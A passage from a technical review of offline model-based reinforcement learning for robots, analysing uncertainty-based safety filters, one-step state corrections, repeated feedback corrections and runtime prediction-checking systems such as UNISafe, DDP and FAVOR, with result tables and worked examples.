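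One test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained 1,000 trajectories, none of which entered the forbidden areas at the top and bottom of the map. Because the true dynamics were known, the researchers could check how well each version of the filter classified states as safe or unsafe:

| Measure and threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
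|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty, calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Epistemic uncertainty, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Epistemic uncertainty, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Density of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Density of the state alone | 99% | 56% |

Raising the threshold did far more harm than lowering it. The last row matters for DASP, which rewards actions whose predicted next state looks ordinary. When the imagined car drove into an area missing from the data, the world model abruptly moved it to a familiar, safe place, so the predicted state looked normal even though the prediction was badly wrong. Judging the state and action together worked much better, which supports the parts of DASP's score that depend on the original state and action.

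In the block task, a simulated arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran 1,000 trials with different starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timed out | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labelled failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
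| Labelled failures and plain disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Plain disagreement, the spread of the networks' mean predictions, had a failure rate two points lower than the epistemic version's, although Seo and colleagues state that the epistemic version had the lowest rate. Plain disagreement achieved its lower rate by stopping the arm from finishing the task in more than a quarter of the trials. The epistemic version gave a better balance between failures and unfinished attempts.

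On a physical arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe, and in 82 per cent with a filter designed to avoid only the labelled failures. The replayed actions did not adapt to the filtering, so the experiment tests how well each filter blocks known bad actions.

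The researchers also compared the filter with a reward penalty. In the block task, a policy trained offline with the penalty failed in 63 per cent of trials. Adding UNISafe to the same policy cut failures to 26 per cent, but a third of the trials then timed out, and success rose only from 36 to 41 per cent. On a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, failures fell from 95 to 36 per cent and success rose from 5 to 41 per cent. The researchers used only one penalty weight, and the RWM-O results show how much the choice of weight can matter.

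UNISafe's main limitation for state correction is that it assumes the robot starts in a familiar state and meets no unexpected disturbance. It is designed to keep the robot within the states covered by its training data. Seo and colleagues warn that if the robot starts outside those states, the filter may choose random or overconfident actions, or even make the situation worse.

### When the models agree and are wrong

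Disagreement can reveal only the part of the error that differs between the models. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_5$ be the five predictions, $\bar{x}$ their mean and $t$ the true next state. Then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + u^2,$$

where $u$ is again the standard deviation of the predictions. Suppose the medium push in the first example really leads to 1.9 instead of 1.2. The average squared error is 0.492, of which disagreement accounts for 0.002. The filter accepts the push, and lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 would make no difference.

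Models trained on the same data with the same design can make the same errors for many reasons. Five networks may all fail to capture a motor's saturation limit, or all learn the same wrong effect for an action because the behaviour policy never varied it. RWM-O's five outputs share a recurrent network, so they all lack any information that network fails to capture. An ensemble of inverse models trained on OSR's copied labels would also share the bias in those labels.

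The method of Lin and colleagues has the same weakness. They prove that its value estimates are cautious, but only if the true dynamics are, with high probability, among the ensemble's models. The method uses the worst of five predictions, which is still too optimistic if the true outcome is worse than all five.

The evidence that disagreement tracks error is mostly encouraging but thin. Li and colleagues plotted both for RWM-O over a long prediction and found that they rose together. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Both tend to grow with the number of steps, so a simple step count would also have risen with the error. State correction needs a measure that ranks single-step predictions from different states. Lin and colleagues describe extrapolation error as highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty, but they cite earlier work for this and do not test it in their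 paper. Qiao and colleagues found that even plain distance from the logged data tracks the true error moderately well, so an ensemble should do better than that to justify the extra computation.

UNISafe's results are stronger evidence that uncertainty is useful, although they measure failures rather than prediction errors. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can count as familiar and still be wrong, and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's own uncertainty.

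A filter that works well near the data can be much less reliable far from them, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of good predictions and 5 per cent of bad ones. Near the data, where perhaps 95 of every 100 predictions are good, only about 0.3 per cent of the accepted predictions are bad. Far from the data, where perhaps 10 of every 100 are good, the filter accepts 9 good predictions and 4.5 bad ones, so a third of the accepted predictions are bad. Training can raise that share further because it optimizes the policy towards actions that both reach the target and pass the filter.

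### Coverage against reliability

A stricter threshold removes some bad corrections, but most of the corrections it removes are for the states farthest from the data. Without them, the policy must extrapolate in those states, which is the problem state correction was meant to solve.

At the noise levels that current methods use, a filter might change little. The perturbed states are so close to logged ones that the models would rarely disagree about them, although they might disagree about unfamiliar actions. Filtering becomes more useful if it allows larger noise. A method could perturb states widely and keep only the corrections on which its models agree. Training would then extend further from the logged data where the physics is easy to predict, perhaps a long way in a smooth, open room but hardly at all near a foot's contact with the floor.

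Narrow data make the trade-off harder. *CCIL* reports that MOReL earned an average return of 152 on Hopper from 25 expert trajectories, compared with 1,984 for plain behaviour cloning, even though MOReL also had access to rewards. MOReL's models may have agreed in too small a region because the data came only from an expert. But MILO, which also relies on a learned dynamics model, earned only 567, so poor models may explain the result better than an overly strict filter.

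Rejecting a correction can still be useful if it triggers another response. UNISafe halts and calls for a person when even its backup action has high uncertainty. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. A robot arm can usually stop safely, while a walking robot that is already falling needs another fallback. This approach also requires running the ensemble during deployment.

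## Short corrections and rechecking after each step

Besides filtering predictions before the agent acts on them, a method can limit the damage from model error by predicting only one step ahead, as SDC and SCAS do, and by observing the real state after every action. Predicting one step keeps errors from feeding into later predictions but doesn't make that one prediction more accurate. Observing the real state helps more, provided the corrections move the agent in roughly the right direction.

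### What predicting one step settles

Zhang and colleagues contrast SDC with methods that train on imagined trajectories. SDC predicts only one step, where they say the model is highly accurate, and immediately steers the agent back. Mao and colleagues say more cautiously that predicting one step in SCAS helps keep the model relatively accurate.

As claimed, model error doesn't compound in either method, because both feed the model's output into a penalty and never back into the model. The upper bound on the error therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps.

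But that single prediction starts from a perturbed state. In the earlier example with a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, the ceiling on the error was 0.01 at a logged pair and 0.25 at a distance of 0.1 from one. The compounded ceiling takes about ten successive predictions near the data to reach 0.25, so a single prediction at that distance can be as inaccurate as the last of those ten. Neither paper reports the model's accuracy at perturbed states, though it is probably still good with noise as small as 0.003.

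"At once" also describes the training objective better than it describes a recovery. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to leave the deleted corner of the maze, and the policy chose another action at each step. Predicting only one step stops errors from compounding inside the model, but mistakes in these actions change the real state, so they can still compound in the environment.

### Short rollouts from real states

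Much of the case for short predictions goes back to MBPO, an online method that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO starts from a state the agent visited in the environment, runs the current policy for $k$ steps inside a learned model, and trains the policy and the value function on the predicted transitions. Because these rollouts start from real states throughout an episode, the agent can practise the late parts of a task without predicting hundreds of steps.

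Janner and colleagues bounded the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. Under pessimistic assumptions about how model error grows as the policy changes, the best rollout length $k$ was zero, which means not using the model at all. The error they measured grew slowly enough to justify a positive $k$, and even single-step rollouts helped considerably.

This is good evidence for one-step predictions from states the agent has visited, but weaker evidence for corrections, which start from artificial states. MBPO also keeps collecting data with its current policy and retraining the model on that data, which an offline method cannot do.

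Short rollouts have their own weakness, which Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) identified in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the log contains only state 0, every action moves the agent up by one, and every reward is 0. Two-step rollouts visit states 0, 1 and 2. Training updates the values of states 0 and 1, but state 2 appears only at the end of a transition, so training never corrects its value. If the network outputs 50 for state 2, a discount factor of 0.99 gives state 1 a value of 49.5 and state 0 a value of about 49. The correct value is 0 for every state, so these values are wrong even though the dynamics are exact.

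Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in existing offline methods with the true dynamics, and the methods failed completely. The learned model tends to be uncertain at states on the edge of the rollouts, so an uncertainty penalty such as MOPO's had been holding down the values of those states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. To fix this, Sims and colleagues use an ensemble of value functions and rely on the low estimates, which guards against inflated values at states whose values are never updated in training.

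SDC and SCAS mostly avoid this problem because their Q-functions learn only from logged transitions. OSR is more exposed to it because its policy also relies on value estimates at perturbed states. The finding also means that replacing the learned model with the simulator isolates model error only if the method doesn't also depend on values at the edge of its rollouts.

### What a one-step penalty misses

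An agent several steps from the data can't get back to it in one action. A distance penalty can still reward each action that brings the agent closer, so this may not matter much in open space.

When an obstacle blocks the direct route back to the training data, the agent may first have to move further from the data, which a one-step distance penalty discourages. Suppose a robot stands in an alcove one metre from the corridor where all the data lie, with a wall in between, and the only exit is two metres behind the robot. Every action that reduces the distance pushes the robot against the wall, so it must start by moving away from the corridor. Similarly, a person who trips may throw a leg out to the side. That posture is further from steady walking than the stumble was, but it prevents the fall.

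In Zhang and colleagues' small square world, agents that started above the training data had to get around an obstacle. SDC beat conservative Q-learning and BEAR, another method that constrains actions, by a wide margin over five runs. However, the training data came from an agent that had already learned the task, with a penalty of 0.1 per step and a bonus of 100 at the goal. The value function and the logged trajectories probably supplied the route around the obstacle. The correction only had to bring the agent a short way back to those trajectories.

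Predicting several steps ahead would reveal a detour, but model errors would compound again, starting from a state outside the data, where the model is already less accurate. A value function could summarise what follows the next step, as SCAS's weights do for logged next states, but its estimates are also unreliable away from the data.

Benchmark scores don't identify a single best horizon. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, MOPO, which trains on imagined trajectories, scored 73.1 on HalfCheetah's medium data, against 46.6 for SCAS. On all six AntMaze datasets, MOPO scored 0, while SCAS averaged 68.5. Training took 900 minutes for MOPO and 140 for SCAS. The two methods differ in too many other ways to tell whether the horizon caused any of these differences.

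### Repeating an imperfect correction

At deployment the policy gets a fresh observation after every action. Let $x_t$ be the real deviation from the target after $t$ corrections, and suppose each correction leaves a fraction $1-r$ of the deviation and adds a constant bias $b$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + b.$$

In the earlier one-dimensional example, $r$ was the gain ratio $g/h$. The deviation stops changing when $x_{t+1} = x_t$, which happens at $x^* = b/r$. Subtracting $x^*$ from both sides gives

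$$x_t - x^* = (1-r)^t\,(x_0 - x^*),$$

so the deviation settles at $b/r$ if $r$ lies between 0 and 2, and otherwise it doesn't settle. With a starting deviation of 1 and a bias of 0.03:

| $r$ | After 1 step | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | −0.47 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
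| 2.5 | −1.47 | 2.24 | −7.49 | 57.0 | Never |

With $r = 0.3$, a single correction falls far short of the target, but ten nearly reach it. An agent that didn't recheck its state after each step would do much worse. Its model predicts that the first action reaches the target, so it would take no further action. If the bias comes from a steady wind, the wind would carry the agent back to a deviation of 1 by the tenth step.

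Repeated corrections don't remove a constant bias, and its source determines how much the gain $r$ matters. A wind that adds $w$ at every step leaves a deviation of $w/r$, which is larger when the correction is weaker. If the model's predictions are instead always $c$ too high, the policy aims too low, so $b = -rc$ and the deviation settles at $-c$ for any $r$.

A tipped robot also keeps falling between corrections. Suppose the deviation would grow by a factor $A$ if the robot did nothing. If the model has $A$ right and only the gain wrong, then

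$$x_{t+1} = A(1-r)\,x_t,$$

which shrinks only if $r$ is within $1/A$ of 1. For $A = 1.2$ that means between 0.17 and 1.83. If the robot corrects itself only at every fourth step, the growth between corrections is $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$, and the range narrows to between 0.52 and 1.48. Checking often therefore makes up for some inaccuracy in the model.

So far $r$ has been constant, but as a recovery progresses, the agent moves into states the data covers better, where the model is usually more accurate. Suppose there is no bias and $r$ rises linearly from 0.3 to 1.0 as the deviation falls from 1 to 0.2. The deviation then falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.31 and 0.03 in three steps. With $r$ fixed at 0.3, it would be 0.34 after three steps.

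The same effect drives an agent further away if it starts too far from its target. Let $r = 1 + |x|$, so that corrections overshoot more as the agent's distance from its target grows. Each correction then squares the size of the deviation, so a slightly stronger initial push can turn a full recovery into a runaway failure. A deviation that starts at 0.9 shrinks to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, while one that starts at 1.1 grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and 4.59.

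Policies trained with SDC, SCAS, OSR or DASP all get this benefit because they act on the observed state. But new observations don't change the network, so if it has learned to correct in the wrong direction, it will repeat that error at each step. Researchers could estimate $r$ in a simulator by measuring the deviation before and after each action.

### Recovering with less extrapolation

Two systems from imitation learning avoid asking a learned dynamics model what will happen in unfamiliar states. In *Back to the Manifold*, a robot arm recovers by climbing the density of its training data. The method trains an encoder $E$ that turns a camera image into a point in three-dimensional space, such that an action shifts the point by exactly that action:

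$$E(s') = E(s) + a.$$

It then estimates the density $\rho$ of the demonstrations in this space, given the first image of the task and whether the gripper is open. The direction in which the density rises most steeply is itself a valid action, so the recovery policy is simply

$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla_z\,\rho(z), \qquad z = E(s),$$

with a step size $\eta$ of 0.05. The robot executes a weighted average of this action and the action of a policy cloned from the demonstrations. Recovery is meant to get more weight where the density is low.

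The main task was to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one, with 120 demonstrations as training data. The same encoder also served a pushing task. These are the rates at which the robot completed each task:

| Test | Cloned policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25% | 55% |
| Pick and drop, policy trained on actions shifted by one time step | 0% | 50% |
| Pick and drop after a random displacement of the gripper | 10% | 70% |
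| Pushing | 20% | 25% |

The gain after a displacement is large, but the main comparison had only 20 trials. With shifted actions, the cloned policy never succeeded by itself, so climbing the density probably did part of the task as well as the recovery. It could do this because the density depends on the object's position, and demonstrations pass through the place where the gripper grasps the object. The pushing task showed little improvement.

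The method assumes that an action has the same effect everywhere, which is equivalent to a known gain of 1. This is a good assumption for a gripper moving through free air, although the paper notes that the arm's current velocity and joint positions also affect where it ends up. The assumption would fail if the gripper pressed against the table. The encoder still has to be accurate in the states where recovery starts, so the researchers recorded six extra trajectories, totaling 1,741 steps, in which the arm moved evenly through its workspace. An offline agent with only a log of the task would not have this data.

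The published formulas would also work poorly far from the demonstrations. For a single Gaussian, the slope of the density five standard deviations from the centre is 0.003 per cent of the maximum slope, so the recovery action is close to zero. With the reported settings, the cloned policy would keep 98 per cent of the weight even where the density is zero. Using the logarithm of the density would solve both problems, and the implementation may do so.

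*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) does not use a model of where actions lead. It retrains visual navigation policies so that unfamiliar images produce unusual internal representations. When an image's unfamiliarity score exceeds a calibrated threshold, a heatmap shows which part of the image is responsible. The robot turns away from that part if it is on the left or right. Otherwise, it backtracks by replaying its recent actions in reverse. It rechecks the camera image as it moves, and after a set number of failed attempts it stops and asks for help.

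Wang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged Spot robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. They compared it with a "blind" version that detected failures in the same way but chose its recovery actions at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot responded correctly, using a navigation policy called DECISION:

| Failure | Correct response | InFeR | Blind version |
|---|---|---|---|
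| Camera images go black | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
| Clutter with a way out nearby | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Person or object suddenly close | Recover | 85% | 55% |

The rates are highest for failures where the robot only had to give up. Among recoverable failures, the robot escaped from clutter in 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 12.1 seconds for the blind version. It sometimes failed to escape because spurious regions in the heatmap steered it back into the clutter. The robot also completed a 300-metre route, indoors and through a park, without human intervention.

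Backtracking still assumes something about dynamics, namely that reversed actions undo the original ones. This is reasonable for a slow robot that receives velocity commands, but false for the cart in the earlier example, whose action is an acceleration. If the cart starts at rest at 0, an acceleration of 1 for one step takes it to 0.005 with a velocity of 0.1. An acceleration of −1 for the next step then brings it to rest at 0.01, twice as far from its starting point as it was before the reversal. Reversed torques also cannot stand a fallen robot up again, and a person may have stepped into the space behind the robot in the meantime.

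### Comparing the prediction with the outcome

An agent that keeps its dynamics model during deployment can measure the model's error, which was impossible during offline training. It predicts the next state, acts, and compares the prediction with the state it reaches.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the agent was at 2 and the model predicted that an action of −1 would take it to the target, 1. If the true gain is 0.3, the agent moves only to 1.7. It can work out the gain from that movement and choose an action of about −2.33 next, which takes it to the target. The same method works if the response is reversed. With a true gain of −0.5, the first action moves the agent the wrong way, to 2.5, and repeating the original correction would move it further away. If the agent instead infers the gain, it can reach 1 with an action of 3.

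In real systems, the gain may change with the state, noise can hide the effect of a small action, and a robot with six motors needs several different actions to tell their effects apart. The agent must also be able to continue after its first mistake. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, which feeds real observations back into its model during the run, comes closest to this idea. Two other systems from 2026 use the comparison as an alarm, without updating the model.

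Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, trained a robot policy together with a world model that predicts how a compressed version of the scene will change. Both share one encoder. At deployment their system, DDP, computes the squared distance between the predicted and the observed scene. If someone moves an object, the distance jumps above a threshold and DDP responds in four steps:

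1. A separate tracking system measures how far the object moved, and the arm shifts by the same amount.
2. The policy stops using the camera and acts on the scenes that the world model predicts, feeding each prediction into the next.
3. When it finishes the subtask, for example by closing the gripper, the arm shifts back.
4. DDP compares prediction and observation again, and returns to the camera if they match.

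This seems to contradict the arguments for frequent observation. The shift is meant to keep the world model in situations similar to its training data. The model continues to predict the scene as if the object had never moved, and the same actions still work because the arm and object have moved together. The design assumes that moving the whole interaction sideways changes nothing else, such as whether the arm can reach the object or what it might hit.

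On a real robot arm, DDP succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (ten on each of three tasks) after an object moved, while an earlier policy with the same tracking but no world model succeeded in one. In simulation, average success over ten tasks was 73.8 per cent for DDP and 23.9 per cent for the earlier policy. The simulated tests are weaker evidence about recovery as a whole, because Hu and colleagues bypassed the detector, fixed the timing in advance and moved the arm by the exact displacement. These tests therefore measure only how well the policy acts on predicted scenes when detection, timing and arm movement are correct.

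Another of their tests shows directly what observation is worth. They left the objects in place and replaced a random share of the observations with predictions:

| Observations replaced | MetaWorld (10 tasks) | Adroit (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 94.0% |
| All after the start | 61.4% | 93.2% |

On MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks, losing half the observations hardly affected the success rate, but losing all of them lowered it by about a third. This fits the argument for rechecking, and suggests that occasional observations may be enough for slow tasks near the training data. On Adroit, a set of tasks with a simulated hand, performance improved with fewer observations. Hu and colleagues think this was because the predictions smoothed the hand's movements. On the real arm, the success rate fell from 90 to 76.7 per cent without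 further observations.

Hu and colleagues list as limitations that the system depends on the tracker and must start in a familiar scene. The system also struggles with several disturbances in a row, and when the gripper slips and the arm's actions no longer have their usual effect.

*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) introduces FAVOR, which keeps checking camera images while the robot acts and uses the earlier prediction as a recovery target. It builds on a world action model, a policy that first generates video frames of how the task should continue and then uses an inverse model to choose 16 actions that would produce them. FAVOR stores these frames, and after every four actions a trained verifier compares the current image with the frame predicted for that moment. If they differ in a way that threatens the task, the robot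 drops its remaining actions. A vision-language model then looks at both images and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The policy follows this instruction for up to 64 actions before the vision-language model checks again.

The target has a lot to recommend it. The policy predicted it before anything went wrong, from a state it knew, and the target describes what the task needs next. But the route back depends on the same frozen model, which now has to generate frames and actions from an unfamiliar state. Qin and colleagues say themselves that neither can be trusted there. They measured success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and on a harder variant:

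| Response to an alarm | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.85% | 72.60% |
| Plan again with the original instruction | 97.92% | 72.60% |
| Corrective instruction without the predicted frame | 98.02% | 72.53% |
| Full FAVOR | 98.10% | 72.98% |

On LIBERO, failures fell from 86 to 76 in 4,000 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce if the two sets of runs were independent. Planning again from the current observation barely helped, as expected if the problem is the model's response in unfamiliar states. The new observation shows where the robot is, but the robot still relies on the same unreliable model to return to familiar states.

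The system detected failures far better than it recovered from them. With the threshold set to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, the verifier flagged 97.1 per cent of failed runs, compared with 73.5 per cent for a plain distance between image features. Yet the complete system prevented only about one failure in nine on LIBERO. Some alarms may come too late, since Qin and colleagues note that the score may rise only after a mistake has become irreversible. FAVOR also intervenes only once per episode, so a robot that drops the bottle a second time gets no further help.
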